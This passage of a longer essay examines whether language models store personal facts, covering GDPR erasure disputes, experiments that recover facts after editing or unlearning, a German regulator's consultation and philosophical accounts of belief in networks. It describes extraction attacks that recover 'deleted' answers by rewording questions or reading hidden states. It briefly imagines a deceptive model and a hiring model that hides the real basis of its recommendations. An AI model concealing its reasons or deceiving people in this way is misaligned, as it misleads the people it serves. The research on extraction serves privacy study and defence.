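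Unlearning or retraining might not help Holmen. If no training document contains the murder claim, there is nothing to remove, and a model trained without his name could still generate a false accusation against him. noyb argues that he can't be sure the output is completely erased unless the whole model is retrained. That is reasonable for a fact the model has learned, but retraining doesn't prevent new fabrications. A filter, reliable search or training the model to decline to answer when it lacks information would help him more.

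### What remains after an edit

If the weights do contain the fact, an edit may change the model's answer without deleting the fact. Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, tested this on 587 CounterFact facts that GPT-J knew, all with single-token answers. They used ROME to make the model give a meaningless reply instead of each answer. The edits worked by the usual measures. Rewrite scores were above 90 percent, and accuracy on random other facts fell by less than 1 percentage point.

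The researchers then tried to recover each answer and counted an attempt as successful if the answer was among 20 candidates. They chose this standard because a short list can be as harmful as a single answer. A stalker with 20 possible email addresses can write to all of them, and someone who asked for her work address to be deleted won't be satisfied if it is still on such a list.

Attacks using the model's hidden states recovered up to 38 percent of the deleted answers, and attacks using only its replies recovered up to 29 percent by rephrasing the questions. MEMIT did worse. On a second set of 454 questions, zsRE, attacks recovered 89 percent of the answers it was supposed to have deleted.

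Correcting a fact by writing in a different answer could make the old one even easier to recover. When ROME made such edits on CounterFact, the old answer was among the 20 candidates taken from the hidden states more than 99 percent of the time. On zsRE, the figure was 21 or 45 percent, depending on the recovery method. CounterFact replaces an answer with another of the same kind, such as Spain with Sweden, so the hidden states may simply still point to countries in general, and some of the recovered answers would then be lucky guesses. Luck would matter much less for a full date of birth, since 20 guesses cover less than 0.1 percent of the dates in 80 years.

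Patil and colleagues also tried suppressing the answer in the hidden states as well as in the output. This reduced recovery from the hidden states from 38 to 2.4 percent, but rewording the question still recovered 28 percent of the answers. Including reworded questions in the edit did not protect against new rewordings. More aggressive edits did, but they reduced accuracy on neighbouring facts by 27.8 percentage points. Patil and colleagues found no defence that worked against every attack.

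### What returns after unlearning

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give an exact definition of removal. Let *θ* be the trained weights, *U* the unlearning procedure and *Y* the correct answer to a question, treated as a random variable. The procedure has fully removed the answer if

*I*(*U*(*θ*); *Y*) = 0,

where *I* is the mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Their example is the founding of the World Health Organization in 1948. If it had happened in 1949 instead, the weights after unlearning should not be predictably different. The definition applies only to answers that nobody could work out from general knowledge. Retraining without the fact would satisfy it, provided that no remaining document gave the answer away.

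Nobody can calculate this quantity for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimated it by experiment:

1. They collected 785 facts that don't help anyone guess each other, such as the years of major events in the twentieth century.
2. They made Llama 3 8B unlearn all of them.
3. They retrained the model on 628 of the facts and tested it on the other 157 with multiple-choice questions.

The retraining did not contain the 157 answers. If the model gave them again, they must still have been in the weights.

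The researchers tested three unlearning methods: RMU, one that lowers the probability of the old text while training on other text, and one that trains on wrong answers. They set the strength so that the model lost at most 5 percent of its accuracy on what it should keep. They then retrained both the unlearned model and the original in the same way, and calculated a recovery rate by dividing the unlearned model's accuracy by the original's. For facts from the model's original training, the recovery rate was at least 88 percent with every method. Even unlearning strong enough to ruin other abilities often failed to remove the facts.

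The results were better for invented people's random birth years, which the researchers had taught the model by briefly training it further. The recovery rate was still high after RMU, but it stayed below 35 percent after the other two methods. A model that had never learned these birth years got up to 31.2 percent right, so there may have been almost nothing left to recover. Tests on invented people can therefore make unlearning look more effective than it is. The experiments on localized unlearning also used invented people, whereas any date that ChatGPT has learned for Schrems probably comes from its original training.

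The researchers also checked that their test can expose facts they had hidden on purpose. They taught a model birth years by changing only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of them by changing only the second half, so what it had learned was still in the first half. Its accuracy on the unlearned birth years fell to 35 percent, but retraining on some of them quickly raised it to 83 percent.

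Deeb and Roger acknowledge that failing to recover facts proves less than recovering them, because an unlearning method might hide each fact in a different part of the network. The test also requires a list of several hundred other facts that the model has unlearned, which a developer has but someone looking for one person's birthday usually does not.

Later methods have worked better when developers prepared for removal from the start, as with selective masking. The evidence is less encouraging for finished models, because the existing methods tested in *LACUNA* suppressed answers but mostly missed the weights that stored them.

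The title of *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (2025) suggests that success with one fact may not carry over to another. *BLUR* (2025) is a benchmark for cases where the material to forget overlaps with the material to keep. Schrems's request is such a case, because he wants ChatGPT to lose a wrong date without losing everything else about him.

### The German consultation

In summer 2025 Germany's Federal Commissioner for Data Protection (BfDI) asked companies and other interested parties how they handle requests to correct or delete facts about a person. The *Consultation on the data protection-compliant handling of personal data in AI models* (2025) defines memorization more broadly than computer scientists do, to include paraphrases that help identify a person. Bortnikov and Gosten presented the results for the Commissioner's office on 29 January 2026 in *Personenbezug in großen Sprachmodellen*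 (2026).

More than half of the 30 responses evaluated came from business, with 36 percent from associations and 17 percent from companies. Academics sent 13 percent, lawyers and public bodies 10 percent each, and private individuals and civil society groups 7 percent each.

Two-thirds thought that whether a model is anonymous depends on the risk in each case. One-sixth thought that models are always anonymous, and one-sixth that they never are. One public body argued, much like the Hamburg Commissioner, that a model trained on tokens is a mathematical abstraction and so always anonymous. Another said it treats no model as anonymous because the conditions for anonymity can hardly be met in practice.

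The digital industry association BVDW (2025) stressed that language models are not databases from which anyone can retrieve personal data, while Bitkom (2025), another digital industry association, wanted developers to demonstrate that the likelihood of extraction is insignificant. The civil society group D64 (2025) accused developers of systematically neglecting measures against memorization.

On requests for access, correction and erasure, the answers were less evenly divided:

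| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Act at the level of the system, on inputs and outputs | 76% |
| Nobody can tell whose data the model contains | 16% |
| Change the law | 4% |
| Machine unlearning is applicable | 4% |

The slides do not give the number of answers, but these percentages would fit 25 exactly. If there were 25, only one respondent considered unlearning applicable.

The 76 percent comes from a small, self-selected group, many of them businesses that would have to pay for anything more thorough, and it does not measure how well filters work. The summary by Bortnikov and Gosten describes system-level measures as the only practical option at present, but also as treating symptoms. Respondents considered retraining effective but too expensive to repeat for each request, and some proposed removing a person's data before the next round of training. One respondent compared unlearning to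 deleting every official picture of Mickey Mouse, which would leave the character in the model because copies and references would remain elsewhere.

### Whether a filter counts as erasure

If weights are always anonymous, as the Hamburg Commissioner holds, they contain no personal data to erase and a filter can be enough. OpenAI would have to block the false answer and delete saved conversations that contain it. A filter that fails when someone rewords the question would not meet even this standard.

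If a model's weights are never anonymous, filtering its outputs does not erase personal data. BLM, Bavaria's media regulator, says in a leaflet that the data remain available to the model, although blocking certain outputs can help protect people's rights. noyb likewise holds that the GDPR covers data a company keeps internally as much as data it shares. By that standard, the fine-tuning that noyb requests for Holmen might not be enough either, because it can also hide information without removing it.

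Every prompt sets off a calculation with the model's weights, and in its consultation the BfDI also asked whether this processes any personal data in them even when the output contains none. If it does, a model that has learned Schrems's birthday processes it whenever someone asks for a recipe, and a filter doesn't prevent that. Retraining would then be the only clearly sufficient response. The DSK, the joint conference of Germany's data protection authorities, has called for AI legislation that could cover the operation of models with memorized personal data and should take people's rights into account.

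Under the risk-based view, which the EDPB's Opinion 28/2024 also takes, a filter does not erase any data but can affect whether the data count as personal. A filter may help a hospital that keeps a model on its own server show that the weights are anonymous for the hospital. It would help OpenAI less, because OpenAI can run its models without the filter, and it would not help a developer that publishes its weights.

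These views lead to different results for a birthday the model has learned, but not for a murder it made up. If the weights contain nothing about the murder, there is nothing to erase from them under any of these views, and Holmen's claim concerns the output and the saved conversation. The model may have learned his hometown and the number of his sons, so the views could lead to different results for those facts.

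## What it means for a network to contain a fact

A request to erase a birthday from a model's weights makes sense only if the weights contain the birthday, but regulators, courts and engineers have meant different things by "contain". Philosophers had much the same dispute over a network with 73 adjustable numbers. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argued that nothing in such a network corresponds to a single belief, and concluded that people have no beliefs if human memory works the same way.

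### Sixteen propositions and a seventeenth

Their Network A classifies sentences such as "Dogs have fur" and "Fish have legs" as true or false. It has 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit, joined by 68 weights. Each hidden and output unit also has a bias, a constant added to its input. The network receives each sentence as 16 zeros and ones, eight for the animal and eight for the feature, so "Dogs have fur" is 11000011 00001111. The researchers trained the network on ten true and six false sentences until its output was above 0.9 for every true one and below 0.1 for every false one. The trained network also classified "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false, although neither sentence was in the training set.

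Network B had the same design and training, except that its training included one more true sentence, "Fish have eggs". In a database, anyone could find the extra entry and delete it, but Ramsey and colleagues found no part of Network B that held the extra sentence. The two networks differed in many places, and none of those differences corresponded to it.

This comparison proves less than it seems to, because training usually starts from random weights, so two networks trained on the same 16 sentences can also differ in every weight. The coding of the sentences is better evidence. The codes for "Dogs have fur" and "Dogs have paws" each contain eight ones, six of them in the same positions, so both sentences depend largely on the same weights.

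The argument from the network to the conclusion about beliefs has four steps:

1. Common sense treats beliefs as functionally discrete, which means that a person can gain or lose one and keep the rest. Henry may wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator.
2. A belief can also cause one inference and play no part in another. Inspector Clouseau believes that the village hotel is closed and that the morning train no longer runs. Either belief would expose the butler's alibi as a lie, and common sense assumes that there is an answer to the question of which one he used.
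3. In Network A, every answer involves many weights and hidden units, and each of them helps with many sentences. It therefore makes no sense to ask whether the stored sentence about fur played a role in a particular answer.
4. If human memory is like this, nothing in it fits the common-sense idea of a belief. Beliefs then belong with phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things release.

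Ramsey and colleagues defended only the conditional claim and thought it too early to say whether human memory is like their network. They also considered three other forms a belief might take in the network. The first is the pattern of activity in the four hidden units when the network processes a sentence. That pattern disappears with the next sentence, whereas people believe for years that kangaroos are marsupials without thinking about it. The second is a disposition to produce the pattern, which does last, but they saw no way to separate the causal role of one disposition from that of another. The third is a discrete code that nobody has noticed, just as a computer may scatter a sentence over many memory addresses and still be able to delete it. They conceded that discovering such a code would seriously undermine their argument.

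### Whether a belief needs its own part

Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, objects to the third step's inference that a proposition's representation has no effects if no separate part of the network represents it. A state spread over many weights can have effects too. She compares beliefs with the gene for sickle-cell anaemia, which has a distinct role in genetics even if the chemical structure that realizes it has no distinct role in biochemistry.

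A network with two weights and no hidden units can store two sentences in the same weights and still have one removed without affecting the other. Let the codes for the sentences be *x*₁ = (1, 1) and *x*₂ = (1, −1), and let the network accept a sentence if *w* · *x* is at least 1. With *w* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ = (2, 0), both sentences score 2, so the network accepts both. Subtracting *x*₂ to remove the second sentence leaves *w* = (1, 1). Both weights have changed, but the first sentence still scores 2, while the second now scores 0. We can also tell which stored sentence is active. When the original network scores the first sentence, the stored second sentence contributes *x*₂ · *x*₁ = 0, so only the first is active.

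Each sentence in this example is spread over all the weights, and both sentences share them, yet they are functionally discrete because their codes are perpendicular. Seventeen codes can't all be perpendicular in a space of 16 dimensions, and the codes in Network B overlap heavily. Removing one sentence there would usually shift the scores of others, though not necessarily far enough to change an answer. Daniel Haybron draws the same distinction in the abstract of a 2000 paper on PhilArchive, arguing that any problem with explaining a network's behaviour by particular stored items comes from storing many items on the same weights, not from spreading each item over many weights.

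In *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, Forster and Saidel (1994) offered their own network as a counterexample. According to Egan, it stores each representation in a distributed way, and one can add or delete a single representation. It is disputed whether the parts that act separately are truly distributed.

Andy Clark's reply doesn't rely on parts. As Stich explains in *Do True Believers Exist?*, Clark holds that a belief caused an action if the person would not have acted without it. Someone who sees a car crash and calls an ambulance would not have called if she hadn't believed that there had been a crash, but she would have called even if she hadn't believed that cats have fur. In response, Stich asks us to suppose that Clouseau reached his conclusion using his belief about the train. Without that belief, he might have remembered that the hotel was closed and reached the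 same conclusion, so Clark's test would wrongly imply that the belief about the train was not the cause.

Backup causes complicate this kind of test in any system. With a network, someone also has to decide what counts as the network without the belief. It could be one retrained without the sentence or one with a few edited weights, and the two may behave differently.

Ramsey and colleagues' second argument was that psychology needs laws about everyone who believes that dogs have fur, but the networks that store this sentence form a "chaotically disjunctive set", with no shared feature that a theory of networks could describe. They had based their picture of networks partly on Smolensky's *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988), in which units stand for features finer than everyday concepts. Smolensky replied in *On the projectable predicates of connectionist psychology: A case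 for belief*. Projectable predicates are those that can appear in laws. A shared feature is easy to find in networks without hidden units. All such networks that accept a sentence *x* have weights *w* for which *w* · *x* is at least 1, so their weight vectors lie on the same side of a plane. But this only restates in geometry that they accept the sentence, and it won't satisfy anyone who wants a common mechanism.

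Stich himself came to doubt the last step. Even if much of what people commonly think about beliefs is wrong, it doesn't follow that there are no beliefs, just as Ptolemy's serious errors about the planets didn't mean that there were no planets.

### Recovering a fact with a limited decoder

The dispute depends on what counts as containing a fact. The most permissive account requires only that someone can recover the fact from the weights. This account has to limit which recovery procedures, or decoders, are allowed. Without a limit, any file would count as containing any text, because the decoder could supply the text itself.

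A decoder can turn the file 0110 into the text 1010 using the key 1100, which has a 1 wherever the two differ. The decoder flips the file's digits wherever the key has a 1. The same method could get *Harry Potter* out of a large enough holiday photo, but the key would be as long as the novel, and all the information about the novel would be in the key.

The remedy is to include the decoder's length and count how many bits the file saves, as in Morris and colleagues' measure of memorization. For a single text, the saving is the length of the shortest program that outputs the text minus the length of the shortest program that does so when it can also read the file. An unrelated photo saves about zero bits. Llama 3.1 70B saves many bits on *Harry Potter*, because a short search program that can read the model and starts from the novel's first words needs little more than the chapter headings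 and a list of corrections to output the book. Nobody can compute these shortest lengths in general, so researchers use substitutes, such as the shortest prompt that produces the text.

Short facts need a different test. A ten-digit phone number contains about 33 bits, and almost any decoder is longer than that, so the decoder could contain the number itself. But if the same short prompt, with only the name changed, produces the correct numbers for a thousand people, the prompt can't contain all of the roughly 33,000 bits. The test must also limit the number of attempts, since a very short program can list every possible phone number.

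Critics can object that any particular limit is arbitrary, but a more serious weakness is that the account doesn't distinguish facts from falsehoods. By this account, a model that has memorized both an accusation and the accused person's denial contains both. Recoverability doesn't show which of them, if either, the model relies on when it answers a question.

### A stable disposition to answer

People also say someone believes something if she reliably gives the same answer. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes active beliefs from dispositional ones, which a person has even while asleep. He places the active ones in a network's activations and the dispositional ones in its weights, where Ramsey and colleagues could find nothing discrete enough to count as a belief.

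We can test for a disposition by asking the same question in many wordings and contexts. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, Chalmers thinks this suggests a false belief. If the answer changes with the prompt, he suggests treating it like what the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls "in-between believing", in which a person neither clearly has nor clearly lacks a belief. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that names Berlin as the capital of Germany but answers Hamburg when the sentence is rephrased.

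However, a disposition to give an answer doesn't show where the answer came from. Network A accepted "Cats have legs" without having learned it. If accepting the sentence meant containing it, a calculator would contain every sum it can work out, and a language model would contain the fact that Mia Müller speaks German even if her name never appeared in its training data. If we also required the model to have learned the fact from a text about it, two models with identical weights could contain different facts because they were trained on different texts.

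### A representation that can be read and is used

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose to look inside the model for a representation of truth, meaning something in the hidden states that marks a sentence as true or false and helps to determine the output. They set four standards for it, which a model can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: the marks are mostly right on questions that the model should be able to answer.
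- Coherence: "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" get the same mark.
- Uniformity: the model marks sentences about cities in the same way as sentences about numbers.
- Use: the model's output depends on the marks in the way it would depend on beliefs.

High accuracy alone does not show that a classifier has found how a network represents truth. In earlier work, the two philosophers tested classifiers that had been over 80 percent accurate at reading truth from hidden states. When they added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell to between 40 and 60 percent. The classifiers had evidently learned to detect something that correlated with truth only in the original sentences.

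A researcher can test whether a model uses a representation by changing it and watching the output. In a hypothetical example from Herrmann and Levinstein, a model advises someone to take an umbrella in the rain. If the researcher shifts the model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false and the model then recommends a newspaper, it was probably using that representation. Chalmers describes a real experiment on a model trained to play the board game Othello. After researchers changed its representation of one square from a black piece to a white one, the model made moves that suited the changed board.

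Chalmers observes that causal tracing, by contrast, relies almost entirely on use. He doubts that it reveals a robust representation of a fact, partly because an edit made with its help works in only one direction. But models have the same limitation with facts they learn in ordinary training, so this is evidence against the robustness of their knowledge in general more than against tracing.

Herrmann and Levinstein admit that it is hard to establish that a model uses a mark without knowing what else guides the model. True beliefs would help both an honest model and a deceptive one, but the two would give different answers. An intervention can also produce an effect through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. A more basic problem is that the account doesn't explain what the weights contain, because the marks exist only while the model processes a sentence. A file of weights on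 a disk has none. A defender can answer that the weights contain the fact because they would produce the mark, but this again treats containing a fact as a disposition, now to give an internal response instead of a verbal one.

### A separate part with its own causal role

Ramsey and colleagues attribute a stricter standard to common sense, under which a network contains a fact only if some part of it represents that fact and can act while the parts for other facts do nothing. An experimenter would test this by switching that part off, which should remove only that fact.

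Under one definition of knowledge that Fierro and colleagues discuss, a model knows whatever is in its "knowledge bank", a component from which known statements could be read off. They knew of nobody who had identified such a component in a language model. In their survey of 105 people, mostly philosophers and computer scientists, 84 percent of the philosophers and 57 percent of the computer scientists rejected the definition.

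This standard for containing information excludes too much. Suppose a program compresses a thousand letters into one archive and stores each repeated phrase only once. Many stretches of the archive then belong to several letters, and deleting one would damage every letter that uses it, but the archive still contains all the letters. Egan makes a similar point about beliefs, that our common-sense idea of them covers what they do and leaves open how a brain realizes them. An engineer who has to delete a fact would find it very useful if the fact had a separate part, but a network can contain the fact without one.

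### Integration with other beliefs

Some philosophers hold that having one belief requires having others. Fierro and colleagues adapt Crispin Sartwell's version of this view into a definition of knowledge for language models. A model fully believes *p* if it has high confidence in *p*, believes everything that follows from *p*, and believes nothing that implies that *p* is false. If *p* is also true, the model knows it. Researchers can test for this by asking the model about the consequences of *p*.

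In one test, Llama 3 8B affirmed that platypuses are mammals and said that they have fur. But it also said that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals don't, which together imply that platypuses are not mammals. By the strict definition, the model therefore doesn't know that platypuses are mammals. It does know this by a looser definition, which covers only relevant consequences and requires only that the answers are probably right.

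Many people who know what a platypus is would give the same answers, because "mammals don't lay eggs" is a rule of thumb with exceptions. More generally, nobody believes everything that follows from their beliefs. People can accept the axioms of arithmetic without believing every theorem. Ramsey and colleagues note that, in the common-sense view, a person can believe that the keys are in the refrigerator and still search the bedroom. Under the strict definition, therefore, people would have almost no beliefs. The looser definition is workable, and measures of belief depth already use something like it, but someone has to choose which consequences are relevant.

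Whether a language model can know anything depends partly on how knowledge is defined. In the survey, 54 percent of philosophers said current models do not know things and 11 percent said they do. Among computer scientists, 31 percent said no and 34 percent said yes. Knowledge has to be true, but a model's weights can contain a false accusation as easily as a correct date of birth.

### Tom Cruise's mother

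In 2023, GPT-4 could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but couldn't name her son when given only her name. The five accounts disagree about whether GPT-4 contained the fact that she is his mother. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's weights, so whether a separate part of the network stored this fact has to be inferred from research on open models.

| Account | Does GPT-4 contain the fact? | Why |
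|---|---|---|
| Recoverable by a limited decoder | Yes | A short question about Cruise brings out her name |
| Stable disposition to answer | In one direction | It answers the question about him and fails the one about her |
| Representation that is read and used | Unknown | Someone would have to test both wordings inside the model |
| Separate part | Probably not | In open models, recall usually involves several layers, which also serve other facts |
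| Integration | No, or only weakly | It misses the most direct consequence of the fact |

The fact is recoverable even when the question is reversed. A program could ask GPT-4 for the mothers of ten thousand celebrities, save the answers and look up Pfeiffer in the list. This takes many queries but no information about her beyond her name. The model's failure to answer a direct question about her therefore does little to protect her from someone willing to write such a program.

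The dispositional account has more difficulty with the case. "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" and "Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is Tom Cruise" describe the same relationship, and a database would store it once. If containing a fact means answering questions about it, the model contains this fact under one description but not the other. One can call this an in-between belief, as Chalmers might, or say that a model contains associations, each from a particular cue to a particular answer. Thinking in terms of associations better predicts what happens after an edit, because changing the answer about Cruise need not affect an answer about Pfeiffer.

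A readable representation might also differ from what the model can output. The model could recognize a sentence containing both names as true whichever name comes first, since recognizing an answer is easier than producing it. It would then meet the standard of coherence for this fact but still be unable to use it in one direction.

### Whether law needs the same account as psychology

Psychologists attribute beliefs to explain and predict behaviour, so they have good reason to ask whether a model uses a fact and connects it with others, and they can do so without settling whether the model has a mind. Chalmers proposes a broader category of "generalized propositional attitudes", under which even a thermostat represents the temperature and has a goal.

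Data protection law has a different purpose. Someone can use a phone directory to find a person's home, even though the directory has no beliefs. The legal test is whether people can get the information with means they are reasonably likely to use, which is equivalent to limiting the decoder. The functional test that some lawyers expect for copyright is similar. Neither test requires the model to believe the fact or connect it with anything else.

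The Hamburg Commissioner's argument that no token is about Mia Müller has the same form as the third step in the argument about Network A. Egan's objection applies to both, since the whole can contain information that no single part contains.

Still, some legal questions depend on more than whether a fact can be recovered from the model. When someone wants a false statement corrected, it matters whether the model is disposed to give that statement reliably or made it up once. Changing the disposition is not enough for erasure if others can still recover the old answer.

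Discrimination cases may even require answering the psychologist's question of whether a network uses the information it contains. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that interviews job applicants and recommends whom to hire. It could give acceptable reasons for every recommendation while race or gender determined the result. An applicant would need to know whether the model used her gender against her. Knowing that someone could recover her gender from the model wouldn't help, since it may be obvious from the interview.
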